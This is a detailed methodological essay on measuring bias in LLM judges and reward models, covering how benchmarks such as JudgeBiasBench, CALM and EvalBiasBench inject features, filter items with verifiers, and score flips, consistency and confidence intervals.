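| Bandwagon, reflection, position | 500 each, unfiltered | 0 | – | – |
| Total | 4,504 | 100 | 95 | 97 |

The totals are good, but each type has only 12 to 16 items, which is too few to be confident about any one type. For formatting, 14 of 16 items kept their order, and a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 64% to 97%. The students also saw the original label and had to say whether it still held. This may have made them more likely to say yes, and it didn't test whether the label was right originally.

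### What the verifier removes

An identity statement leaves the rest of the answer unchanged, so it should rarely change which answer is better. But Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 173 of the 500 gender items and 203 of the 500 race items.

Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with the statement. The bandwagon pairs were not filtered, and on their original versions Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the human label only 74.0% of the time and OpenAI's o4-mini 72.8%. If Gemini 2.5 Pro is about as accurate, it would reject about 130 of any 500 pairs even with no bias added. The statement itself may have caused the remaining rejections, roughly 40 for gender and 70 for race. The verifier may have been biased, or it may have rated answers lower because of their odd opening. Sentiment lost only 103 items, so ordinary disagreement could account for all of them.

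Removing pairs with doubtful labels is useful, but the pairs that remain are easier. On the original versions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on 94.8% of the remaining gender pairs and 88.7% of the remaining length pairs, compared with 74.0% of the bandwagon pairs. Bias tends to affect verdicts less on easy pairs. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran most of CALM's tests on seven LLM judges and eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. In most tests, the added feature changed 30% of the verdicts that the typed decision models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The nine filtered bias types in JudgeBiasBench may therefore seem to affect judges less than the three unfiltered ones partly because their pairs are easier to judge.

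A verifier that shares the bias under test distorts the results more, because it removes items that would expose the bias. Suppose that rewriting 500 items to test formatting bias reverses which answer is better in 50 of them. The verifier rejects those 50, but the formatting also leads it to reject 100 of the 450 sound items, leaving 350. A judge with exactly the same weakness would have failed those 100 items, or 22% of the sound ones, but it fails none of the remaining 350. Another judge also fails 100 of the 450 sound items, but the verifier rejected only 50 of those, so this judge's failure rate drops from 22% to 14%.

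Lai and colleagues also made the items in JudgeBench-Pro by injection, but they used adversarial filtering. They kept only the biased variants that the open model Qwen3-32B misjudged, and checked by hand that the bias had caused the mistake. This left 1,178 of 6,200 variants. JudgeBiasBench's filter removes a model's failures instead, so a judge could look more vulnerable to bias on JudgeBench-Pro than on JudgeBiasBench even if the same model had written all the rewrites.

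Zhou and colleagues tested whether the choice of verifier matters, but on a separate set of items made for training judges. GPT-4o wrote many of the wrong answers in that set and also acted as verifier, discarding 11.9% of the items. A second verifier, Qwen3-235B-A22B, agreed with its decisions 83.7% of the time, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the decisions depend mostly on the items. This agreement rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because a verifier that kept every item would have agreed with GPT-4o 88.1% of the time. Having people check a sample of the discarded items would be more informative, but the human check left those items out.

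### What else a rewrite changes

The paper gives one example of a discarded item. A user writes "I want to argue with you", and the better answer offers a civil debate and asks for a topic. The worse answer, after a rewrite to improve its formatting, is a set of debate guidelines with a heading and steps. The verifier preferred the guidelines, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the rewrite accidentally improving the content. But the formatting may have biased the verifier, since the user asked for an argument and only the first answer offers one. In that case, the pipeline discarded a good test of formatting bias.

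Language models also make small, unrequested changes when they edit text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such changes in *RATE*, using a case where the right result was obvious. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change whether a review began with a vowel and leave everything else alone. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. A reward model gave one review −7.6 in its original form and −5.6 once it began with a consonant. Taken at face value, the difference would be a two-point penalty for beginning with a vowel.

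Their remedy is to rewrite twice. Let *y* be an answer that has the feature, Re(*y*, 0) a rewrite without it, and Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1) a second rewrite that puts the feature back. The effect of the feature on the reward *R* is then the average of

$$R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

GPT-4o has now rewritten both versions, so both have correct spelling. The review scored −5.6 again when its opening vowel was restored, so the apparent penalty for opening with a vowel disappeared. The method works if rewriting causes similar unwanted changes in both directions and those changes affect the score separately from the feature being tested.

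JudgeBiasBench compares a rewritten pair with the original, so any tidying by Gemini 2.0 Flash counts towards the measured bias. Editing both answers helps because both get tidied, but the worse answer may have more mistakes to correct and so improve more. A fairer baseline would be the same pair rewritten without changing the feature being tested.

CALM usually changes only one answer, or adds a sentence to the prompt. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo lengthen the worse answer, attach an invented citation, or rewrite an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. They added most of the other biases with fixed sentences, such as a remark that one of the assistants loves pasta. For the tests of length and tone, GPT-4-Turbo had also written the two original answers, which reached the same result but differed in clarity.

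Five people checked CALM's rewrites for the intended bias and for any others. For each kind of rewrite, they found the intended bias in at least 98.4% of cases and no unintended bias in 90.2% to 97.4%. One example in the CALM paper lengthens a terse calculation of a dot product but also fills it with phrases like "ya know?" and "it's like", so a judge that marks it down may be reacting to the chattiness rather than the length. The check of JudgeBiasBench included no question about unintended biases.

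Another CALM item asks whether "laughter" belongs on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Both answers correctly say no, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the clearer one. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote that answer in an angry tone, ending with "Get it right!", and the judge switched to the other on the grounds that the confrontational tone might put users off. Shouting at a user is arguably a real fault in an answer, though the paper presents the switch as sentiment bias. The judge also missed a flaw in the item, since the answer it first preferred places "laughter" after "litter" in the alphabet, when it comes before "lever".

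Results from Lukassen and colleagues suggest this kind of problem may be common. Some of CALM's emotional rewrites changed the verdict of almost every LLM judge and others changed almost none, so differences between items explained 90% of the variation. Either some pairs are hard for any judge, or some rewrites damage the answer. As the authors say, only human judgments of the same items could show which explanation is right.

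### Which answer gets the feature

CALM added an emotional tone to each answer in turn. GPT-4o kept its original verdict only 24.3% of the time when the better answer was made angry, but 98.7% of the time when the worse answer was. The judges were biased against emotional answers, which led to mistakes only when the better answer was the emotional one. If CALM had changed only the worse answers, GPT-4o would have appeared almost unaffected by emotional tone.

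JudgeBiasBench tests only that arrangement for its seven rewritten types. This may be why sentiment looks fairly harmless there, with only 5.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts becoming incorrect.

Padding and citations have the same problem in CALM, which gives them to the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues also gave them to the better one. All five LLM judges from 2026 then proved biased against padding, which CALM's own version of the test could not have revealed. With an invented citation on the worse answer, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model rose from 66% to 81%. With the citation on the better answer, it fell to 41%. The rise looks like good judgment, but the model was avoiding the citation wherever it appeared. (Since the citations were fake, and some of them implausible, avoiding them may be partly reasonable.)

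The position test in JudgeBiasBench can similarly miss a bias toward the second answer, because the original version always shows the better answer first. Suppose a judge gets 60 of 100 pairs right in either order, gets 10 wrong in either order, and chooses the second answer in the remaining 30. It gets 60 pairs right in the original version and 90 after the swap. None of its right verdicts turns wrong, so its bias sensitivity rate is zero. A judge that chooses the first answer in those 30 pairs is equally biased, but it goes from 90 right to 60, a rate of 33%. The test would detect both biases if half of the original pairs showed the worse answer first.

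Answer order also affects the reflection test. The better answer comes first, so a judge that favours the first answer is less likely to be swayed by the inserted phrase. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 52.8% of its right verdicts on the position test but only 13.5% on the reflection test. For the open model Qwen3-8B, the figures are 45.8% and 7.1%. Position bias may partly explain why the phrase seemed to affect these models so little. The better answer comes first throughout CALM's data, so Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order.

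### How strong a dose

Editing both answers instead of one roughly doubles the bias's effect on the gap between their scores. For example, if a reward model gives the better answer 4.1 and the worse one 3.6, and good formatting adds 0.3 points, then adding formatting to the worse answer raises it to 3.9, and the better one still wins. If the better answer also loses its formatting, it drops to 3.8 and the verdict flips. The model's bias toward formatting is the same in both cases, but it produces a wrong verdict only when both answers are edited.

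Adding a strong bias to an answer helps show whether judges have that bias, but it is a poor measure of how often the bias matters in ordinary use, where two answers seldom differ so clearly in one respect. Bias types are also hard to compare because the size of the change varies. In JudgeBiasBench, a formatting item changes both answers throughout, while a gender item adds a short statement to one of them. If formatting causes more wrong verdicts than gender, the judges may be more sensitive to formatting, or the formatting items may make a larger change.

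The verbosity set by Yang and colleagues tests an extreme difference in length. Its items are school maths problems, each with a right answer and a wrong one from a small model, Gemma 2B. In the original version, the right answers average 103 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the wrong ones 139. The biased version cuts each right answer to its final number, about 2 tokens, and leaves the wrong answer unchanged. Across eight judges, 31.3% of the verdicts went from right to wrong, compared with 12.5% to 15.0% on the sets for position, bandwagon and sentiment.

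This doesn't show that length is the strongest of the four biases. The other three sets swap two answers, claim that 90% of people prefer the wrong one, or change the tone of every option in a multiple-choice question. None of these changes is equivalent to cutting 98% of an answer. The cut also removes the working, which many people would count as part of a good answer to a maths problem. A judge that chooses the worked solution without checking it has still made a mistake, but the missing explanation could be as much the cause as the length.

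The wording of an added sentence matters too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that examine the record of an AI agent's actions, after adding a note with someone's opinion of the work. The note's effect grew steadily as its wording went from "might" to "definitely", and was larger when the note was attributed to an expert than to another LLM judge. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as meaningless text of equal length.

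Results are mixed on whether a larger claimed majority has more effect on a judge. Ye and colleagues found no consistent difference between majorities of 60% and 90%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept slightly more of its verdicts at 90%. Lukassen and colleagues found that 90% had more effect than 60% on all eight typed decision models. They used 439 questions, compared with 150 in CALM, so the earlier test may have been too small to detect the difference. Alternatively, the two kinds of judge may respond differently to the size of the majority.

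In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) presented three more sets of 500 items, for authority, confidence and formatting. Llama 3.3 70B edited both answers in each item, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did for JudgeBiasBench. It added fake studies, firm assertions or neat equations to the wrong answers and made the right answers plain or hesitant. The team checked 50 items of each type and confirmed that the items read naturally and kept their facts, but reported no failure rate. The team also reported no scores for the unedited pairs, so a wrong verdict could result from the added bias or from the judge's inability to identify the right answer even without it.

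The authority and confidence items both come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.0% on the confidence items and 78.8% on the authority items. Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller open model, scored 92.8% and 51.0%. If the two sets contain similar questions, lack of knowledge can't explain gaps this large, and the fake citations in the authority items are the likelier cause. It is still unclear whether citations are more persuasive than a confident tone in general, or whether Llama 3.3 70B made the authority items stronger than the confidence items.

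### What more items can fix

The most obvious advantage of adding a bias to existing answers is that it produces more items. With 300 to 500 items per bias type, chance affects the results far less than with the 12 to 17 in EvalBiasBench, and the questions come from a wider range of sources. The items are also cheap to remake when judges improve. For example, Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

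Adding a bias to existing answers takes little work, so benchmark makers can include controls that would be tedious to write by hand. Lukassen and colleagues added a neutral note, which said that an assistant was a software engineer, to compare with CALM's notes about identity. For a typical typed decision model, the identity notes changed about 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance and the neutral note about 4, so the identities themselves seem to have made no difference. On JudgeBiasBench, one reward model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2, lost 55.0% of its right verdicts when the better answer opened with a statement about race. The benchmark has no neutral statement for comparison, so this could be prejudice or a tendency to mark down any answer that begins by describing its author.

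Another useful control is an edit that should change the result. *MM-JudgeBias*, which tests judges of answers about images, includes items in which a black rectangle replaces the picture. A judge should lower its score for these items because it can no longer check the answer. On average, GPT-5.1 lowered its scores by only 19% of the possible amount. On a benchmark with only irrelevant edits, a judge that barely changes its scores would appear robust.

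Adding more items does not correct a fault that all of them share. The 500 bandwagon items in JudgeBiasBench all make the same kind of claim about a majority, so they measure the reaction to that claim precisely but provide little evidence about reactions to other ways of reporting an opinion. Adding items also does not correct for the tendencies of the model that rewrites the answers or for faults that the verifier consistently misses. Hand-written items have faults too, but these tend to differ from item to item, so they are less likely to skew every result in the same direction.

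If the human check is representative and 2 in 16 formatting items have the wrong label, a flawless judge would be scored as losing about 12.5% of its right verdicts. Two of the strongest judges that Zhou and colleagues tested, Kimi K2 and o4-mini, lost 12.2% and 13.7%. Their measured formatting bias could therefore be almost entirely real or almost entirely due to wrong labels. Checking another hundred or so of the existing 304 items by hand would do more to settle this than generating thousands of new ones.

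## How bias is scored

The 12.2% for Kimi K2 and the 13.7% for o4-mini are bias sensitivity rates (BSRs). Other benchmarks use other scoring rules, and the choice of rule can change which of two judges looks less biased, even when their verdicts stay the same.

### Scores that compare two versions of an item

If a judge sees an item both with and without an irrelevant feature, and always chooses one of the two answers, there are four possible outcomes. It can be right both times (*a* items), right only without the feature (*b*), right only with it (*c*), or wrong both times (*d*). With *N* items in total, these counts give four scores:

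$$\text{accuracy on biased items} = \frac{a+c}{N} \qquad \text{robustness rate} = \frac{a+d}{N}$$

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{b}{a+b} \qquad \text{net loss} = b-c$$

Suppose there are 100 items, and *a* is 70, *b* is 10, *c* is 5 and *d* is 15. The judge's accuracy on the biased items is 75%, its robustness rate is 85%, its BSR is 10/80, or 12.5%, and its net loss is 5 items.

EvalBiasBench has no versions of its items without the biasing feature, so accuracy on it can't separate errors caused by bias from the judge's other errors. A judge that gets the same 75% of items right with or without the feature scores 75%, and so does a judge whose accuracy falls from 95% to 75% when the feature is present.

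CALM's robustness rate ignores which answer is better, so a judge that is wrong both before and after an item is changed counts as robust. The flip counts that Zhou and colleagues publish for JudgeBiasBench show that a less accurate judge can keep more of its verdicts. JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained to judge, was right on 53.4% of the original items, barely better than guessing, but kept 76.9% of its verdicts after the change. GPT-3.5-Turbo was right on 69.1% and kept 73.2%. Lukassen and colleagues count an unchanged verdict as a failure on one of CALM's tests, because that test ruins the reasoning in the better answer.

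BSR removes most of the judge error, but *b* includes every right verdict that turned wrong, whatever the reason. Even if the verdict would have changed when the judge was given the same item again, BSR counts the change as bias.

### The same flips in different orders

These scores can differ widely, as the table below shows for four of the strongest judges on JudgeBiasBench. The flip counts and BSRs are from Zhou and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from those counts.

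| Judge | Right at first (of 4,504) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | BSR | Net loss | Accuracy on biased items | Robustness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3,777 | 384 | 291 | 10.2% | 93 | 81.8% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,757 | 444 | 222 | 11.8% | 222 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| o4-mini | 3,774 | 476 | 273 | 12.3% | 203 | 79.3% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 3,620 | 437 | 340 | 12.4% | 97 | 78.2% | 82.7% |

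By BSR, the order from least to most biased is Claude, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Kimi. By net loss, it is Claude, Kimi, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, so Kimi moves from last place to second. Accuracy on the biased items gives a third order. The robustness rate gives a fourth, with DeepSeek-R1 slightly ahead of Claude.

BSR is the risk that a verdict which would have been right is wrong on the biased version. It is useful when individual verdicts matter, for example when a model in training could learn to add the biasing feature to its bad answers. Net loss is the fall in overall accuracy, which is 2.1 percentage points for Claude and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1. This measure is more relevant when the judge only needs to be right on average.

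Another advantage of net loss is that random flips tend to cancel out. Two runs on the same unchanged item are interchangeable, so neither is more likely to be right, and an inconsistent judge flips from right to wrong as often, on average, as from wrong to right. The judge has far fewer wrong verdicts to flip, but it flips a larger share of them. Claude changed 40% of its 727 wrong verdicts and only 10% of its right ones, as one would expect if its close calls were concentrated among the wrong ones.

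If all 291 of Claude's wrong-to-right flips were random, about 291 of its 384 losses probably were too. The change in the item would then account for the other 93 losses, or 2.5% of the verdicts that were right at first. If none of the flips were random, the figure would be 10.2%. The same reasoning gives ranges of 2.7% to 12.1% for Kimi, 5.4% to 12.6% for o4-mini and 5.9% to 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1. These ranges overlap so much that the counts alone can't establish which judge is least biased. Zhou and colleagues take the surplus of right-to-wrong flips as evidence that the losses are systematic. They are right about the surplus, but BSR also includes the remaining losses, which could be random.

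Net loss can mislead too, because it also cancels out real biases. JudgeBiasBench adds both a confident tone and an emotional tone to the worse answer. A judge biased toward confident answers might lose 60 right verdicts on the first test, and a bias against emotional answers might gain it 60 on the second. Its net loss would be zero, although it has two biases. Judges that start with more wrong verdicts also have more that can become right, and Kimi had 884 of these to Claude's 727. For most bias types, the verifier checked only the changed versions, which may also have added to the gains because the items that passed may be easier in that form.

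Even the BSR order depends on how the scores are averaged. Zhou and colleagues calculate a BSR for each bias type and weight it by the number of items of that type. Dividing all the losses by all the originally correct verdicts instead gives 12.6% for o4-mini and 12.1% for Kimi, which reverses their order. Kimi's BSR was highest for position and bandwagon bias, which count for less in the second calculation because Kimi's original accuracy was lowest on those types.

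### Measuring random flips with a rerun

The simplest way to find out how many flips are random is to give the judge the original items again, unchanged. Zhou and colleagues' flip statistics include no such rerun. Ye and colleagues did run one for CALM, and they call the share of verdicts that stay the same the consistency rate (CR):

$$CR = \frac{\text{items with the same verdict in two unchanged runs}}{N}$$

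On CALM's questions from human-preference data, GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.6% of its verdicts when the same prompt was repeated (its consistency rate). It kept 85.8% when the prompt named the models that had supposedly written the answers, so the names had no measurable effect. When the prompt claimed that a majority preferred one answer, it kept only 63.8%.

Ye and colleagues report the two rates side by side without subtracting one from the other. Lukassen and colleagues do subtract, and call the difference the excess:

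$$E = CR - RR$$

where *RR* is the robustness rate. For GPT-4-Turbo the excess is about −0.2 points for model names and 21.8 points for the claimed majority. These figures are approximate, since CALM has one consistency rate for the whole set of questions and the majority test used only some of them. The subtraction can reverse a comparison. By the robustness rate, the typical typed decision model looked steadier than the typical LLM judge from 2026 in eight of eleven tests. By the excess, it did so in only three. Typed decision models seldom change a verdict at random, and the robustness rate had credited them with this as if it were resistance to bias.

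Random flips also put a floor under BSR. On average, half of the changes between two unchanged runs go from right to wrong, so a judge with no bias at all would have a BSR of about

$$\text{BSR from chance} \approx \frac{1-CR}{2 \times \text{accuracy}}$$

On CALM's preference questions, GPT-6.1 Sol repeated 98.2% of its verdicts and was right 76% of the time. An unbiased judge with these rates would still get a bias score of 1.2%, because some of its verdicts change when a question is repeated. Claude Haiku 5.5 repeated 90.7% and was right 72% of the time, which would give an unbiased judge a score of 6.5%. The difference of about 5 points is more than twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 on JudgeBiasBench.

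The excess can understate a feature's effect, because a random flip can undo a flip that the feature caused. If the feature changes 20% of a judge's verdicts and 10% flip independently at random, the total share changed is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. Subtracting the 10% leaves 16%, which is less than the true 20%. The excess also counts every change alike, whether the new verdict is right or wrong. To correct BSR itself, one would subtract the share of originally right verdicts that turn wrong on the rerun.

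### How often judges flip

For a more detailed measurement, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The flip rate for a pair is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of runs, and the other terms count the verdicts for each answer and for a tie. The mean flip rate was 13.6% at temperature 1, the default. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 8 of the 29 pairs, but the median rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. At temperature 0, the mean fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

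Yagubyan concludes that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun, but this is probably too low. If a judge chooses one answer in 40 of 50 runs and the other in 10, its flip rate is 20%, but two randomly chosen runs disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If we ignore ties, two runs with a mean flip rate of 13.6% would disagree on between 14% and 24% of pairs, depending on how the flips are spread across pairs.

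These rates are likely to be higher than a typical benchmark's because Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Answer order also varied at random between runs, so some of the flips may come from position bias.

The rate at which verdicts change on a rerun varies between judges, so one judge's rate can't be used for another. In Ayyagari's reruns, the rates for two models from the same company, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, differed by a factor of about 40. The rate also depends on the items. In Lukassen and colleagues' reruns, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3% of its verdicts on the preference questions but only 0.8% on questions with a definite answer. Each judge therefore needs a rerun on the items it will be tested on. This need not take many requests, because one set of reruns can be used for many bias tests.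 Lukassen and colleagues' reruns made up 972 of the 15,195 requests they sent to each judge.

### Neutral changes

A judge can give the same verdict every time an identical item is rerun, yet change its verdict when the formatting or prompt wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Clef Flash, a typed decision model, changed no verdicts in Lukassen and colleagues' reruns, but it changed about 9% when they put the same question and answers into separate fields instead of one block of text. Yagubyan tested two judging prompts with the same meaning on ten pairs, with 20 runs per prompt. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair.

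Tests that add a feature therefore need a second control, such as a neutral note or a rewrite that leaves the feature alone.

Suppose a judge gets 800 items right. It then gets 20 of them wrong on an unchanged rerun, 48 on a neutral rewrite, and 96 on a rewrite that adds formatting, which makes its BSR 12%. Random flips account for 2.5 points and rewriting in general for another 3.5, which leaves 6 points for the formatting. Without the rerun and the neutral rewrite as controls, all 12 points would count as formatting bias.

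### Pairs that should tie

Soumik avoids the need for an original version by using pairs of roughly equal quality. The signed bias score is

$$b = P(\text{judge chooses the answer with the feature}) - P(\text{judge chooses the other})$$

If a judge chooses the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, the shorter one in 10, and calls 10 a tie, its score is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. Random choices average out to zero, but opposite preferences on different kinds of tasks can also cancel out. GPT-4o's score for markdown was only +0.10 overall, although it was +0.40 on factual questions and −0.45 on creative writing. Preferring an answer because it is actually better also counts as bias, for example if markdown makes it easier to read.

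Mistakes in how pairs are ordered and scored can matter as much. Soumik's length pairs were meant to have the longer answer first, but the model that wrote them sometimes produced an expansion that was shorter than the original. The longer answer came first in 34 pairs and second in 16. Soumik initially scored these pairs by position, so a judge that always chose the longer answer would have scored (34 − 16)/50 = +0.36 instead of +1. In the markdown pairs, the markdown answer always came first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have appeared biased toward markdown. Soumik fixed this by adding the same pairs in reverse order.

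Soumik also included 25 pairs to separate length from quality. In each pair, one answer is complete and the other is the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that penalizes long answers, or fails to detect missing content, should do badly on these. A judge that always chooses the longer answer would get all 25 right, so a high score doesn't show that the judge rewards completeness rather than length.

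### Position and length without edited answers

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measure position bias by showing each pair in both orders and calculating

$$\left| P(A) - 0.5 \right|$$

where *P*(*A*) is the share of verdicts for whichever answer comes first. If the first answer wins 120 of 200 verdicts, the score is 0.1. Showing both orders matters, because otherwise the first answers might simply be better. Ties need a rule as well. If a judge declares a tie 20% of the time and splits its other verdicts evenly, *P*(*A*) is 0.4, and the score is 0.1 unless one leaves out the ties.

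This score is different from the share of verdicts that change after an order swap. A judge that picks at random has no position bias, but half of its verdicts change. A consistent judge can still be strongly biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself across repeated runs and 0.192 for position bias. Because the bias score is an absolute value, the first answer could have won either about 69% or about 31% of the time.

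Soumik tests for position bias with two identical answers, which rules out differences in quality. But *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* found that its judges always rated identical answers a tie, even though they had a strong position bias when the answers were only similar. A bias score of zero on identical pairs may therefore show only that the judge detected that the answers were identical.

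For length, Norman and colleagues use the Pearson correlation between the verdict and the difference in length:

$$r = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{len}(A) - \mathrm{len}(B),\ \text{verdict}\big)$$

Suppose that in four pairs answer A is longer than answer B by 100, 50, −50 and −100 words, and the judge always chooses the longer answer. If a verdict for A counts as 1 and a verdict for B as 0, the correlation between length difference and verdict is 0.95. An unbiased judge would get the same correlation if the longer answer were the better one in all four pairs, so the measure does not separate length bias from a preference for quality. It is also sensitive to extreme cases. If a fifth pair has an answer A that is 1,000 words longer and obviously wrong, and the judge rejects it, the correlation falls to −0.25.

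### Changes too small to flip a verdict

Scores based on verdicts miss the effect of a feature that shifts the judge's probability without changing the winner. In four of their tests, Lukassen and colleagues found that the typical typed decision model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of the prompts. These shifts matter most in training, where the probability itself serves as the reward.

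For reward models, Zhou and colleagues report the average margin, which is the better answer's score minus the worse one's. The margin shrank for all seven models after the researchers added the features. Each model has its own scale, so raw margins aren't comparable between models and the proportional change is more informative. The margin fell 7% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from 9.15 to 8.54, and 45% for Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2, from 2.64 to 1.44.

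For judges that grade single answers, *MM-JudgeBias* uses one formula for edits that should lower the grade and another for edits that should leave it alone. With a grade of *y* before the edit, *ŷ* after it, and a scale from 1 to *S*, they are

$$BD = \frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1} \qquad BC = 1 - \frac{|y-\hat{y}|}{\max(y-1,\;S-y)}$$

averaged over the items, leaving out any with *y* = 1 for BD. If a grade falls from 8 to 6 on a ten-point scale, BD is 2/7 or 0.29, and BC is 0.71. A judge that always gives 8 gets a perfect 1 for BC but 0 for BD.

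## How many items a conclusion needs

Each of these scores is a share of a set of items, and another set of the same kind would give a somewhat different share. This difference tends to be larger when there are fewer items. EvalBiasBench has only 12 to 17 items per bias type. Park and colleagues list 24 to 34 in their results table because they count each item twice, once for each order of its two answers.

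### Two orders are not two items

Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders guards against position bias, but the second verdict on an item adds little information about how the judge would do on other items. A judge that picks an answer because of a fake citation when that answer comes first will probably pick it when it comes second. If a judge always picks the same answer in both orders, 24 verdicts on 12 items give no more information about its performance on other items than 12 verdicts would.

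Most judges fall somewhere between that case and full independence. Survey statisticians use a quantity called the design effect to measure how much related results inflate the variance of an average. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, applies it to tests of language models. For groups of *m* related results with a correlation of ρ within each group, it is

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

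With two orders per item, *m* is 2 and the design effect is 1 + ρ. The correlation ρ can be calculated from a judge's accuracy and how often it keeps its choice after an order swap. On LLMBar, Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o kept its choice 89.5% of the time and GPT-3.5 64.7%. The correlations are about 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.27 for GPT-3.5, so 24 verdicts on 12 items are equivalent to about 15 and 19 independent verdicts, respectively.

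GPT-3.5's higher score does not show that it is a better judge. If a judge changes its choice when the answers are swapped, it gets one verdict right and one wrong, so the item scores 50% whatever its content. A judge that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50% on any set of items. That score would be perfectly precise, but it would not measure how the judge reacts to length or citations.

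Park and colleagues published only total scores for EvalBiasBench. A score of 20 out of 24 could mean ten items right in both orders and two wrong in both, or eight right in both and four right in only one. Without item-level results, the cautious choice is to count 12 items rather than 24.

### An interval for 10 right out of 12

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a judge that gets *k* of *n* items right, the Wilson interval is

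$$\frac{k + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 \pm z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + \tfrac{1}{4}z^2}}{n + z^2}$$

where *z* is 1.96. If a judge gets 10 of 12 items right, the top of the fraction is 11.92 ± 3.18 and the bottom is 15.84, so the interval runs from 55% to 95%. The judge could be only slightly better than a coin or almost always right. Entering the same result as 20 out of 24 gives 64% to 93%, which cuts the width from 40 points to 29 without any new items.

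For 10 out of 12 right, the more familiar formula, *p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*) with *p̂* standing for *k*/*n*, would give 62% to 104%. For 12 out of 12, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the judge could never fail, while Wilson gives 76% to 100%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the familiar formula, which relies on the central limit theorem and therefore needs a large number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results from models whose true accuracy was known. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, were also too narrow.

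Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For 10 out of 12, the Bayesian interval also runs from about 55% to 95%, so the choice between them hardly matters here.

### Comparing two judges on the same items

Two judges usually see the same items, and a comparison should use this. If an item is hard, both judges tend to fail it, and its difficulty cancels out of the difference between them. McNemar's test does this by ignoring every item on which both are right or both are wrong. Let *b* be the number of items that only judge A gets right, and *c* the number that only judge B gets right. If the judges are equally good, each of these items is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The *p*-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

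$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

(If *b* equals *c*, *p* is 1.) This is the exact version of the test. For larger counts, researchers often use an approximation. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows the common rule of switching to it once 25 items differ.

If two judges differ on five items and all five favour judge A, *p* is 2/32, or 0.0625. With six items it is 2/64, or 0.031. The judges must therefore differ on at least six items, all in the same direction, to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) also uses this minimum to plan experiments. For a bias type with 12 items, a gap smaller than six items, or 50 percentage points, cannot be significant. If one item favours judge B, judge A needs eight in its favour, and the gap must be at least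 58 points. The smallest gap that could be significant is 35 points for the 17 length items and 7.5 points for all 80 items together.

These limits assume a single right-or-wrong result per item, such as "right in both orders". Half credit for items that a judge gets right in only one order requires a different test, which randomly swaps the two judges' results within each item. The judges' scores must still differ on at least six items, but each difference could be half a point, so a gap of 25 percentage points on 12 items could be significant.

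Treating the two orders as separate items can make a weak result look strong. Suppose judge A is right in both orders on three items that judge B gets wrong in both, and the judges agree on everything else. McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.25 when each item counts once, but *p* = 0.031 when each order counts separately, because the three differences become six.

### The tests in the EvalBiasBench paper

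In one of their two significance tests, Park and colleagues compared their own judge, a Llama 3 8B model trained partly on 8,504 counterexamples to common biases, with each of the other judges. They used a two-proportion *z*-test, which treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of items. Only GPT-4o significantly beat their judge on any type of bias, scoring 91.7% against 50.0% on nested instructions.

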